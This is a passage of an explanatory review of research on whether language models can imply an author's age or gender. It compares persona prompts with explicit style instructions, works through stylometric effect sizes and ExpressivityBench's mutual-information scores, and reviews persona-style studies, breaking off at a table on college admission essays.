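# Can language models imply an author's age or gender in text? Persona prompts and explicit style instructions compared

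## How writing reveals an author's age and gender, and two ways to ask a model for it

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. People often ask these models to write in somebody else's voice. A novelist may want dialogue for a teenager, and a company may want simulated customers of different ages to test a customer service chatbot. One way to ask is a persona prompt, which tells the model who it is or whom to write as ("you are a 17-year-old girl") without saying how that person writes. The other is an explicit style instruction, which names features of the text, such as short sentences, few hedges or a casual tone, and need not mention any person.

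Either prompt may produce text with a demographic signal, meaning any feature from which a reader or a computer program can infer the author's age, gender or similar attribute. To judge whether it has, we need to know what these signals look like in human writing, where researchers have counted them for decades. The differences between groups are real, but they are smaller than most people suppose and hard to separate from differences in topic and audience.

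### Counting style

Stylometry measures writing style by countable features, traditionally to settle who wrote a disputed text. Grieve explains in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* (2023) that most stylometrists compare how often authors use function words, which are small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "and" or "she". These words appear in every text, whatever its topic. Analysts often say that writers choose them without thinking about them, but Grieve doubts this for edited prose, where the author has probably reread every word many times.

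Psychologists do similar counting by category, using a standard tool called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). It calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on its lists for categories such as articles, pronouns, negative emotion or social life. A 20-word sentence with two articles scores 10 for articles. LIWC is useful for thousands of pages but crude for a single sentence, because it ignores context.

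The same counts can help researchers guess which group an author belongs to. In *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues analysed blogs downloaded in August 2004 from a site where bloggers stated their age and gender. They kept 19,320 blogs, averaging about 7,300 words each, in three age groups: 13 to 17, 23 to 27, and 33 to 47. They left gaps between the groups because bloggers can age several years while writing a blog, and they balanced the numbers of men and women in each group. The collection is available to other researchers as *The Blog Authorship Corpus*.

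Argamon and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new texts. The better classifier put 77.4% of blogs in the right age group using function words and the thousand most informative words for age; always guessing the largest group would have scored about 43%. It almost never confused teenagers with bloggers over 33, and most of its errors involved bloggers in their twenties. The best result for gender was 80.5%, against 50% for random guessing. Function words alone gave 69.4% for age, while the informative words alone gave 76.2%, so topic predicted age better than grammar did. Teenagers wrote about school, home and fun, and older bloggers about politics, business and family.

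The markers of age and gender also overlap almost completely. Teenage bloggers and women used more personal pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, while older bloggers and men used more articles and prepositions. Of the 316 words that were highly informative about both age and gender, all but "husband" fit this pattern, so if women used a word more than men did, teenagers also used it more than people over 33 did. Frequent personal pronouns therefore suggest that an author is young or female, but not which, and changing a text to sound younger may also make it sound more feminine.

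All the blogs date from the same time, so these results cannot separate the effect of being 15 from that of belonging to the generation that was 15 in 2004. Argamon and colleagues also found that once they controlled for differences in style, the differences in content nearly disappeared, and vice versa. One explanation they consider is that women and teenagers more often keep diary-like blogs while men and older people more often comment on the news, and that this choice of genre shapes both vocabulary and grammar.

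### How small the differences are

High accuracy on 7,300 words of blog text is weak evidence of accuracy on a short message, where the size of the gap between groups in a single feature matters more. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) mainly study how such gaps change when a language model rewrites a text, but they first measured the gaps in the human originals. For gender, they used floor speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, half of them women, aiming for 4,000 words per speaker.

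| LIWC category | Men | Women | Gap in a 300-word text | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 8.52% | 8.01% | men use about 1.5 more | 0.52 |
| Social words | 7.51% | 8.26% | women use about 2 more | 0.36 |
| Tentative words | 1.41% | 1.30% | men use about 0.3 more | 0.28 |
| Anxiety words | 0.06% | 0.07% | women use less than 0.1 more | 0.26 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Sourati and colleagues state it for social and anxiety words, and the values in the other two rows follow from their test statistics. For articles, the spread is about one percentage point, so the average man and the average woman differ by roughly half as much as a man typically differs from the male average. The result for tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", goes against the common belief that women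 hedge more.

Suppose that men's and women's article rates follow bell curves of equal width, and that a reader guesses "man" for rates above the midpoint and "woman" for rates below it. The reader will be right with probability Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 60% for articles and 57% for social words, assuming the reader has about 4,000 words to count.

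Guessing is even harder from a 300-word message, which contains about 25 articles. If articles fell at random, the count would vary between messages with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.083 × 0.917), or about 4.8. Two messages by the same person will often differ by five articles or more, while the gap between the groups is only 1.5. This extra noise lowers the reader's chance of guessing correctly from articles to about 56%.

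The group averages are still quite certain because the noise cancels out over many people. With 355 speakers in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is about 0.075 percentage points, and the measured gap is seven times as large. A researcher can be almost sure that these men used more articles than these women, but would still have little idea whether a man or a woman wrote the next message.

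Combining many features helps somewhat. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on the speeches and scored them by F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for perfect sorting. The average score was 0.694 for gender and 0.351 for four age groups, compared with 0.495 and 0.244 for random guessing. Llama 3.1, a language model they simply asked to do the sorting, scored 0.494 for gender, no better than chance, and 0.121 for age, well below chance. Individual age markers were also weak. For example, the correlation between a speaker's age and their use of words about the future was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

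These figures come from politicians addressing a chamber, and everyday messages may show larger or different gaps. The speeches also span 1873 to 2017. Sourati and colleagues balanced the sample by sex, party and age group but don't describe balancing it by period, so part of the gap between men and women could reflect differences between eras. Wyss and Overdorf (2025) note in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* that programs for predicting age and gender generally overfit the domain they were trained on, so one trained on blogs, for example, tends to do worse on other kinds of text.

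### Register as the rival explanation

In linguistics, a register is the variety of language suited to a situation. An exam answer and a chat message belong to different registers, and they differ in the features that stylometrists count. People use more pronouns face to face because speaker and listener can see the same things, and more past-tense verbs in stories because the events are over.

Grieve argues that register, rather than social background, explains why stylometry works. Sociolinguists who study social groups normally compare different ways of saying the same thing, such as "trunk" and "boot". Counting "the" does not fit that method, because English has no other word that could replace it. Register researchers, by contrast, have long measured how often grammatical forms occur, and they explain changes in those frequencies by what the forms do. On this view, two authors differ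 in their function words because they approach the same task differently.

To support the claim, Grieve compared two newspaper columnists with very similar social backgrounds. William Hague and Charles Moore are white, upper-class British men of similar age, educated at Oxford and Cambridge, and both wrote conservative opinion columns for the *Daily Telegraph*. Grieve took 130 columns by each and reduced the frequencies of the 50 most common function words to a few underlying dimensions. On the main dimension, 94.6% of Hague's columns scored on one side of zero and 91.5% of Moore's on the other. A second analysis, using 66 grammatical features from register research, distinguished the two men just as well, and its scores correlated with those from the first at 0.90 in absolute value. The second analysis was also easy to interpret. Moore tells stories, with many past-tense verbs and third-person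 pronouns, while Hague builds arguments with long noun phrases and predictions using "will" and "would".

The case study shows that register is enough to tell two authors apart. Because both authors are men of similar age, it can't rule out that age and gender also help.

In *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, Gracheva (2023) compared how much grammatical variation was associated with register and how much with the author's age, gender and individual style. The data were texts by 112 speakers of various ages and backgrounds in seven registers, including emails, text messages, essays, business memos and interviews. Gracheva extracted four dimensions of variation, such as one running from spoken-style elaboration to dense information. Register accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation on three dimensions and 38% on the fourth. Age and gender never accounted for more than 0.1%, and the individual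 author never accounted for more than 1%.

Age and gender did not predict the variation even when Gracheva looked within each register. That analysis avoids the bias towards register in the combined data, where a statistical search for the strongest patterns will find the differences between text messages and interviews. The design could still miss a small gap in a single feature, like the half-point gap in articles, because each dimension combines many features and the study had only 112 people.

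Some evidence, however, does link what people write to their demographic group. Wyss and Overdorf trained a program to recognise individual Reddit users by their style, then removed the true author from the list of candidates so that the program had to name someone else. It tended to name a user who shared the true author's demographic characteristic; for age, they compared people born around 1970 with people born around 2000. Shared interests and posting habits may explain part of this link, because the users chose what to comment on.

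These findings are consistent if age and gender largely affect what people choose to write and how they choose to write it, and only slightly affect their grammar once the task is fixed. A writer's age shows in blogs, where people choose freely, but hardly shows when everyone has to write a business memo.

Readers who infer age from register can badly misjudge an author. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, collected three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal and the most hedged, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. In July 2026 Lee asked six language models to match each answer to its author. DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did so in 81%. Claude Fable 5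 matched it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but when it had to estimate the author's age without a list of candidates, it came close in only about a quarter. Lee picked the three answers because they run against expectation, so the error rates can't be applied to ordinary texts, but the boy's answer does show that a teenager writing for a teacher can sound formal and cautious.

### One request, four prompts

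The difference between the two kinds of prompt is easiest to see when the task stays the same. Suppose a tenant asks a model, "Write an email to my landlord. The heater stopped working on Monday, and I want a repair this week." This request can take four forms.

| Prompt | What comes before the request | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing | The whole style |
| Bare persona | "You are 19 years old." | Whether the age should affect the style, and how |
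| Persona plus "write as" | "You are 19 years old. Write as a 19-year-old would." | Which features of style go with the age |
| Named features | "Use fewer than 80 words, short sentences, contractions, no hedges and a casual greeting." | How to fit those features into the email |

The no-persona prompt provides the baseline needed to tell whether a casual greeting came from the stated age or from the model's usual way of writing to landlords. The bare persona is a persona prompt in the strict sense. A model could satisfy it by changing only the content, such as by mentioning an exam or a first flat, without changing its writing style.

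The prompt with "write as a 19-year-old would" gives an identity, like a persona prompt, and asks for a manner of writing, like a style instruction. It names no countable features, so the model has to supply its own picture of how 19-year-olds write. Studies of personas often use wording of this kind, and results obtained with it should not count as evidence about prompts that only state an identity. If the extra sentence changes the style and the age alone does not, the model had some picture of young people's writing but did not apply it unasked.

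With a named-features prompt, the person writing the prompt chooses the style features instead of leaving that choice to the model. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of simulated customers for testing service agents, contrasts telling a model "what you are" with telling it "what to do". In its feature-based version, a sociolinguist set target levels by hand for eight features: questions, message length, hedging, politeness markers, fillers, capitals, abbreviations such as "lol", and positive or negative feeling. The conventional version described the same customers by traits, motivations, communication style and example phrases. Because it included some style information, it too was closer to a hybrid than to a bare persona.

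An advantage of a countable target is that anyone can check whether the text meets it. But a text that meets it may still not read as the work of a 19-year-old, because the person who chose the features may have been wrong about how 19-year-olds write. Even an accurate imitation could show little of the writer's age or gender in the heater email. By the congressional figures, an 80-word email from a man would contain on average 0.4 more articles than one from a woman, and a real 19-year-old tenant who wants the heating back on may write to the landlord as formally as Lee's student wrote to the teacher.

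## What it means to convey an author's identity without stating it, and how it is measured

A text conveys its author's age or gender implicitly when a reader can infer it even though the text doesn't mention it. If the tenant with the broken heater writes "I'm 19 and this is my first flat", the email states the age. If the email doesn't mention age but has a casual greeting and uses "literally" twice, and the landlord guesses that a young person wrote it, the email conveys the age implicitly. *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to do this expressivity, or "showing, not telling".

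The boundary between stating and implying an author's identity is blurred in practice. If a blogger mentions "my wife", most readers will infer that the blogger is male without paying attention to the style. Names, titles and pronouns can be even stronger cues. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), a program used such cues to identify the gender of the person in 9,600 generated narratives, and its answer matched the gender stated in the prompt for 90.5% of them. We can learn little about writing style from that figure, because a single "she" can be enough to identify the person's gender.

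Language models often make their hints too obvious. *Beneath the Surface*, a study of how models communicate through subtext, found that models gave overly literal clues 60% of the time in one test environment. A high rate of correct guesses about an author is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of cue readers used.

### Author, audience, character and user

A text can carry information about several people at once. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, separate the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. A 19-year-old woman might write to her 60-year-old landlord about her grandmother's cold bedroom, and each person could affect the wording.

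Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers on these roles and tested them on sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten to suggest a particular gender in one role. A classifier trained on the author's gender identified it correctly 78% of the time, but identified the gender of the person described only 47% of the time, no better than chance. A classifier trained on the gender of the person described did nearly as well on the author (68%) as on that person (70%).

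Stories can imply a character's age through life events. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), three models wrote stories without instructions about the protagonist's age. The median protagonist was 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. Just 24% of the stories stated an age, so most of the age estimates relied on details such as career stage and family relationships. This matters for persona prompts because a model told to be a 70-year-old woman could write about grandchildren without changing its prose style.

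Chat models add a fourth person, the user who types the prompt. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, point out that researchers use "persona" both for a role assigned to the model and for a profile of the user it serves. *DAIQ* (2025) examines how models guess a user's gender from a question alone, and finds that they tend to guess "female" when the question concerns care or travel. A model could make such guesses and still be unable to write as a woman would.

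### Change, recoverability and fidelity

Even a study that concerns only the author may measure any of three things. The first is whether the prompt changed the text, compared with what the model writes when the prompt names no persona. The second is recoverability, or how well a reader can tell from the text which attribute the prompt specified. The third is fidelity, or how closely the text matches what real people with that attribute write. (For explicit style instructions, a study can also measure stylistic adherence, meaning whether the text has the requested features.) Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, although each can occur without the others.

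A prompt can change a text without revealing anything about the persona. *What's the Difference?* (2025) compares 500 outputs for each combination of prompt and persona and searches for word patterns that distinguish them. Some patterns echoed the persona's description. But with a "conservative" persona and a question about discrimination, the model tended to answer "partially true" instead of the required "true" or "false". A reader who saw only that answer would have little reason to guess the persona. Similarly, if a "17-year-old" prompt made emails 10% shorter, the difference might not help anyone guess the age.

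A reader can also identify the attribute correctly when the prompt has barely changed the text. *Despite her age* found that stories written without a specified age resembled the models' stories about younger adults more than those about older adults. Asking for a younger adult may therefore change the story very little, and a reader who guesses "young" will still be right. This can happen for one age group but not for all of them, because readers could not tell the groups apart if every age prompt produced the model's usual text.

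A caricature can achieve recoverability without fidelity. After the matching test described earlier, Lee showed each model the true ages and asked it to explain its choices. According to some of DeepSeek V4's explanations, it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence, but both appear in the 45-year-old man's answer. DeepSeek V4 would probably attribute a generated text to a teenager if it contained enthusiasm for hockey and a misused "whom", whether or not teenagers write that way.

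Text can be faithful to its author's identity without letting readers recover it. The clearest cases come from real people, whose writing is authentic by definition. In *Controlling Human Perception of Basic User Traits*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Guntuku and Ungar (2017) showed readers sets of 20 tweets, each set written by one person from a group of 100 men and 100 women. Readers guessed the gender correctly 76.7% of the time when the tweets were chosen at random. When the researchers used a classifier to pick each person's 20 tweets that looked most like the other gender's, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and readers guessed that the men were women more often than they guessed correctly. Product reviews can be just as uninformative. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers read 300 reviews whose authors had disclosed their gender. They could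 not agree on an answer for 18% of the reviews and judged only 6% to be definitely by a man.

Fidelity is the hardest of the three to establish for generated text, because it requires comparable writing by real people. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) compares simulated children with recordings of real children's speech and finds no significant difference on standard linguistic markers, but it claims only that the simulation is plausible. The recorded situation differs from talking to an AI system, and no large collection of children's conversations with AI systems exists. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of a match, since a small test can miss a real difference.

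Another common substitute is whether readers mistake generated text for human text. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created 300 fictional people and had GPT-4 describe how each would probably write. Models playing these people then posted 7,823 comments in simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to reflect their profiles strongly but not reveal them explicitly. Human judges barely beat random guessing at telling the comments from real ones, but a comment can seem human without sounding like a person of the assigned age. Each profile had eight attributes, and after manual checking the researchers could confirm 1,110 of the 2,400 from the comments, a little under half.

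### How ExpressivityBench measures recoverability

Tint and colleagues developed the most direct test of whether models can convey an author's age or gender implicitly. An earlier version, *ExpressivityArena*, tested the idea in small experiments on tasks such as poetry and programming. The 2026 benchmark uses the same procedure for nine tasks: age, gender, political slant, writing skill, emotion, tone, genre, formality and suitability for children.

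1. The researchers choose a type of text and a set of labels. For both age and gender, the text is a blog post. The gender labels are "author is male" and "author is female", and the age labels are under 20, between 20 and 30, and above 30.
2. They tell a model to write a post that conveys one label, not to mention that label explicitly, and not to convey any of the others. If the label itself appears in the post, they generate another.
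3. They give the post to a grader, GPT-4o, without revealing the intended label. The grader has to choose from the list and may not answer "none".
4. They repeat this for 50 posts per label, which gives 100 posts for gender, 150 for age and 1,550 texts per model across all nine tasks.
5. They calculate how much information the grader's guesses contain about the intended labels, and divide it by the result for human-written texts that the same grader has judged.

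The human texts for age and gender are 500 posts per task from the Blog Authorship Corpus, the collection in which function words and topics predicted bloggers' ages. A final score of 1 therefore means GPT-4o can infer the attribute from a model's posts about as well as from real bloggers' posts.

Step 5 uses mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *s* is the intended label and *ŝ* is the grader's guess, then

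I(*s*; *ŝ*) = Σ p(*s*, *ŝ*) log₂ [p(*s* | *ŝ*) / p(*s*)],

where the sum runs over every pairing of label and guess. The fraction compares how likely a label is once we know the guess with how likely it was beforehand. If the guesses are useless, the two are equal, every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

Suppose half of a set of posts are meant to sound male and half female, and a grader guesses 75% of each half correctly. Before we see a guess, our uncertainty about a post's intended gender is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterward, the guess has a 75% chance of being right, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits. The guess therefore provides 0.19 bits. Human-written blogs scored 0.18 for gender, which corresponds to about 75% correct guesses on a balanced task like this one.

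The same calculation works for the models. Gemma 2 had the lowest gender score, 0.08 of the human level. Multiplying by 0.18 gives 0.014 bits, or about 57% correct guesses. GPT-4o had the highest, 1.34, which gives 0.24 bits, or about 78%. GPT-4o's score is almost 17 times Gemma 2's, but the grader makes only about 21 more correct guesses in every 100, because near chance, mutual information grows with the square of the grader's advantage over random guessing. Halving that advantage cuts the score to a quarter.

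Very low scores are also unreliable. Random guesses about 100 posts will match the labels slightly better or worse than expected, and either deviation raises the mutual information. Random guessing would therefore score about 0.007 bits on average, half of Gemma 2's score.

The percentages are also approximate because they assume that the grader errs equally often in both directions and that there are as many men as women. The models' posts met the second condition, but the human posts apparently did not. In the part of the study with human graders, the uncertainty about gender was 0.78 bits instead of 1, which corresponds to a split of roughly 77 to 23. Tint and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing each result by the available uncertainty, so 0.18 is strictly a share of the possible information. On a balanced task, this share equals the number of bits.

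### Results for age and gender

The table gives the scores for four of the nine tasks, with human-written text set to 1. The percentages in the gender column come from the conversion above.

| Model | Age | Gender (implied correct guesses) | Emotion | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.73 | 0.08 (57%) | 2.94 | 1.83 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.96 | 0.14 (59%) | 2.91 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 | 0.83 | 0.37 (65%) | 2.18 | 2.29 |
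| Llama 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.54 (68%) | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.56 (68%) | 2.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 1.34 (78%) | 3.32 | 3.22 |
| Mistral | 1.06 | 1.21 (77%) | 3.00 | 2.87 |

Every model conveyed emotion and genre far more clearly than the human texts did, but the age and gender scores were mostly below 1. The age scores correspond to a narrow range of grader accuracy. If the grader's errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, it labeled about 73% of human blogs correctly, 63% of Llama 3.1's texts and 74% of Mistral's, compared with 33% for guessing. All seven models therefore conveyed something about the requested age.

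The human level is low for both age and gender. Before testing any models, Tint and colleagues asked university students to judge human-written texts, collecting 74 judgements for each task. The students' guesses contained 30% of the possible information about age and 19% of that about gender, compared with 97% for tone. The researchers dropped the tasks on authors' hobbies and professions because the figure was only 3% for each. A score of 1 therefore means nearly perfect recognition for tone but only about three correct guesses in four for gender. The highest possible score is 1.06 for tone, about 3.3 for age and about 5.6 for gender.

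The students' success with gender is close to what other studies found. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) showed people 20 tweets by one author. Individual guesses about the author's gender were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote of nine readers was right 85.8% of the time. How well gender can be recovered therefore depends on the number of readers as well as on the text.

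Tint and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models "struggle with sociolinguistic signals, lagging behind human baselines". This is accurate for political slant and writing skill, where no model reached the human level, but too sweeping for age and gender. Mistral exceeded the human level on both, GPT-4o exceeded it on gender, and Gemma 3 nearly matched it on age.

The uncertainty in the scores weakens the claim further. Tint and colleagues resampled their results 10,000 times to estimate this uncertainty. For age, the human range is 0.38 to 0.48 bits, and every model's range overlaps with it, though the ranges for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 barely do. For gender, the human range is 0.11 to 0.17 bits, and only the two Gemma models' ranges fall entirely below it. Overlapping ranges don't prove that two results are equal, and raw bits give the models a slight advantage because the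 models' labels are evenly divided, which leaves more information to convey. The two Gemma models still clearly fall short of human writing on gender, but the other comparisons are uncertain.

### Reading a score above the human level

A higher score is better only if the aim is for the intended identity or emotion to be recognised. GPT-4o's poems about joy scored well on emotion with lines such as "My heart bursts with radiant sunshine and glittering laughter", which few people would write. Tint and colleagues suggest that beyond some point a stronger signal makes a text read as unnatural, a possibility they call hyper-expressivity. They did not test where that point lies for age or gender.

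The Twitter experiment shows how much exaggeration a high score could reflect. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues also showed readers the 20 tweets that looked most typical of each author's own gender, and accuracy rose to 91.3%. The mutual information calculated from their published counts is about 0.59 bits for these tweets and 0.22 for random ones. Under the method Tint and colleagues use to score models, the typical tweets would get about 2.7. Each tweet was real, but nobody's account consists only of their most stereotypical tweets. A model can exaggerate in the same way by filling a whole post with features that real authors use now and then.

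One remedy is to penalise distance from the human level in both directions. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated conversations between people with assigned traits, such as having a turtle named Timothy. It measures whether a program can match a conversation to the right persona, whether each speaker keeps a recognisable style, and whether the dialogue flows naturally. The style score is 1 minus the relative distance from the human result, so a simulation that is 20% more or 20% less distinctive than the human result gets 0.8. If we apply that rule to the gender scores, Mistral gets 0.79, GPT-4o 0.66 and GPT-4.1 0.56. GPT-4o loses its lead but stays ahead of the models that conveyed too little. The rule corrects only for the strength of the signal, so a model could still match the human level exactly by using the wrong features.

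Using GPT-4o as the grader raises a different problem, because it could reward posts that match its own stereotypes. It also graded its own writing. It came first in five of the nine tasks, including gender, but third from last in age, so any advantage from grading itself was not consistent. Lee's results show how badly GPT-4o can misjudge age. In 42 attempts to match the three exam answers to their authors, it got all three wrong 24 times, compared with about 14 expected from random matching. It usually attributed the boy's formal answer to the 28-year-old woman. If a model wrote formal, cautious posts for every author above 30, GPT-4o might well mark them as correct because it also associates that style with older authors.

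Tint and colleagues chose GPT-4o because they wanted the grader that answered most like a person, even if another was more accurate. It agreed with the students' answers 92% of the time, which supports using it to predict what human readers would infer. This agreement does little to rule out stereotyping, because people stereotype too. Flekova and colleagues found that readers relied mostly on accurate stereotypes but gave them too much weight, and Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, found that over 10% of Twitter users do not write in the way a crowd associates with their sex. The students judged only human-written texts, and the 92% covers all the tasks together, so agreement could be lower when judging age or gender from generated posts.

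Cues unrelated to style can also raise the score. The automatic check in step 2 removes a post only if it contains the label, such as "author is male". A post that mentions "my wife" or "my retirement party" would pass, and the grader could use those words. Tint and colleagues filtered the human posts the same way, so both human and model-written posts may include such cues. However, the benchmark does not separate what the author talks about from how the author writes.

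The comparison with human writers is also uneven. The bloggers were writing about their lives, and most had no reason to advertise their age or gender. The models were told to convey the attribute and avoid conveying the alternatives, which encourages them to emphasize contrasts between groups. With that help, it is less surprising that GPT-4o conveyed gender better than the bloggers did, and more surprising that most models did not.

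The same instruction limits what we can learn about personas from the benchmark. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which draws on the prompts of 47 earlier papers, classifies persona prompts by how they assign the role and how they describe the demographic group. Tint and colleagues' prompt assigns no role. Unlike a bare persona prompt, it says that the purpose of the text is for the writer to be recognised as, say, a woman. It also names no features of style, so the benchmark does not test explicit style instructions either.

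All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest version of GPT-4.1 tested is from April 2025. Newer models may handle the task differently, at least as readers. In Lee's matching test, GPT-4o assigned 25% of the answers correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, assigned 63%. When Lee added a sentence reminding the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol improved to 84%, while GPT-4o showed no detectable change. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, an option ExpressivityBench's grader did not have, and sometimes explained that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous sample.

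## Whether persona prompts change how the text is written

ExpressivityBench asked models to make an author's age or gender recognisable. Persona prompts normally don't include this instruction, so the model must infer whether the persona should affect its style. In most experiments, a persona measurably changes the text, but the change is often small and does not reliably bring the text closer to what real people of that age or gender write.

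### Four generations on Reddit

*An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs* (Malik, Jiang and Chai, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of persona style with human style. The researchers chose 35 personas, covering four generations, 14 places, ten professions and seven political positions. They matched each persona to a Reddit forum, using r/teenagers for Gen Z and r/Millennials, r/GenX and r/BabyBoomers for the other generations. They took 100 posts from each forum and ten human comments on each post, 35,000 comments in all. They then gave the same posts to GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B and asked for ten comments in the persona's voice.

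Their three prompts assigned an identity and also asked for matching language, which makes them "write as" prompts rather than bare personas. One told the model to take the role of, say, a person from New York City and to "stay true to the language styles of this role". The other two had similar instructions.

To measure style, Malik and colleagues used a program that scores each comment on 768 attributes, such as whether the author uses a negative tone. They kept the 20 strongest attributes per comment and grouped attributes that tend to occur together into eight styles. The "Simple" style dominated the texts, so they dropped it and rescaled the other seven to add up to 100%. The human Gen Z profile, for example, is 24% "Cheerful", 22% "Direct" and 15% "Analytical", with smaller shares for most of the rest.

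They compared profiles using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(*i*) is the share of style *i* in the human comments and Q(*i*) its share in the model's comments, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*i*) ln [P(*i*) / Q(*i*)].

The result is zero when the profiles are identical and rises as they differ more. Llama 3's Gen Z persona was only 17% "Cheerful", which adds 0.242 × ln(0.242/0.168), or 0.088. It was too "Direct", at 30%, which subtracts 0.070. The seven terms sum to 0.087, a close match.

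Mixtral's Gen Z persona scored 5.51, about 63 times as high, but nearly all of that comes from two styles missing from Mixtral's profile, "Judgmental" (11% of the human comments) and "Unenthusiastic" (15%). Dividing by their zero shares would make the divergence infinite, so Malik and colleagues added a tiny constant to the shares. Their published figures imply a constant of about one ten-billionth. With that value, the two missing styles contribute 5.34 and the other five only 0.17. A constant of 0.001 would reduce the total to about 1.4. A style that the model uses but the human group lacks adds nothing to the score, because P(*i*) is zero, which makes the term zero.

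A more robust measure is the share of one profile that would have to move between styles to match the other. The table gives the published divergence first, then this share, calculated from the published profiles.

| Persona | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 0.087 (19%) | 5.51 (50%) | 2.25 (27%) |
| Millennial | 0.416 (39%) | 0.083 (11%) | 0.505 (35%) |
| Gen X | 1.64 (29%) | 0.571 (18%) | 0.145 (24%) |
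| Baby boomer | 0.575 (26%) | 0.716 (36%) | 0.978 (43%) |

Mixtral's Gen Z persona is still the worst match in the table, but by the second measure it is 2.6 times as far off as Llama's instead of 63 times. Neither model is consistently better at imitating age, because Mixtral comes closest for millennials, where Llama is furthest off.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the models' styles are not drastically different from those of people in the same groups, which is a generous reading of the age results. The personas differed from their own generation by 30% on average, about as much as the four human generations differed from one another (28% on average, with a range of 19% to 44%). Six of the 12 persona profiles were closest to their own generation, when three would be expected by chance. All three baby-boomer personas were closest to Gen X.

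Even those six matches may be partly due to the posts, because the models answered posts from the matching forum. Replies to a post on r/teenagers may differ in tone from replies to one on r/BabyBoomers, whoever writes them. Malik and colleagues also compared the personas with comments that the models wrote without one. For Llama, the divergence between the baby-boomer persona and no persona was 0.019, so the persona hardly altered the style, while the divergence for Gen Z was 0.48. GPT-3.5's figure for Gen Z was 4.17, probably inflated by another zero.

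Anyone can comment on r/GenX, so the human profiles are better evidence of how people write in each forum than of how each generation writes. Some of the 768 attributes concern content, such as words about family or leisure, rather than style. The study also dropped "Simple", a style in which models and people may differ a good deal. It did not test gender.

### Children and older adults

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (Chu, Terhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual town in which the model DeepSeek-V3 planned the days of simulated consumers. Chu and colleagues observed informally that here, too, elderly personas hardly differed from middle-aged ones, and that a 7-year-old asked for coffee when tired. They suspect that the cause is training text written mostly by internet users aged about 18 to 45.

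They did not measure language, and some of the traits they found missing in the elderly residents, such as health worries and unfamiliarity with technology, are stereotypes. The set-up also left little room for a personal voice, because the prompt for planning a day contained about 7,100 characters of rules, locations and memories, and the model had to reply in a fixed data format.

Persona prompts did change the language when models played children. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 play children of different ages and compared their replies with CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with real children. Without any example dialogues, the models followed the main trends of development. As the stated age rose, their utterances became longer and grammatically more complex, their vocabulary became more abstract,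 and they repeated less of what the adult had just said. GPT-4o was closer to the real children on most measures, but Llama 3 did better once both models had seen examples.

This is the clearest evidence that a stated age can change grammar as well as topic. But small children are a special case, because their age limits the sentences they can produce. Adults of 30 and 70 can use the same grammar, and the differences between them are slight and overlapping, like those found in blogs and speeches. Success in imitating a 3-year-old is therefore weak evidence that a model can make an email sound like the work of a 19-year-old rather than a 35-year-old.

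### College essays with and without the applicant's identity

College admission essays allow a stricter comparison, because applicants and models can answer the same questions and universities know who the applicants are. The first of these studies, *Large Language Models, Social Demography, and Hegemony* by Alvero, Lee and colleagues, used no personas. Its appendix gives word counts for essays by applicants to a public university system and a private engineering school, and for essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions.

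| Share of words, public university | Applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than six letters | 19.8% | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| Function words | 55.8% | 44.5% | 42.2% |
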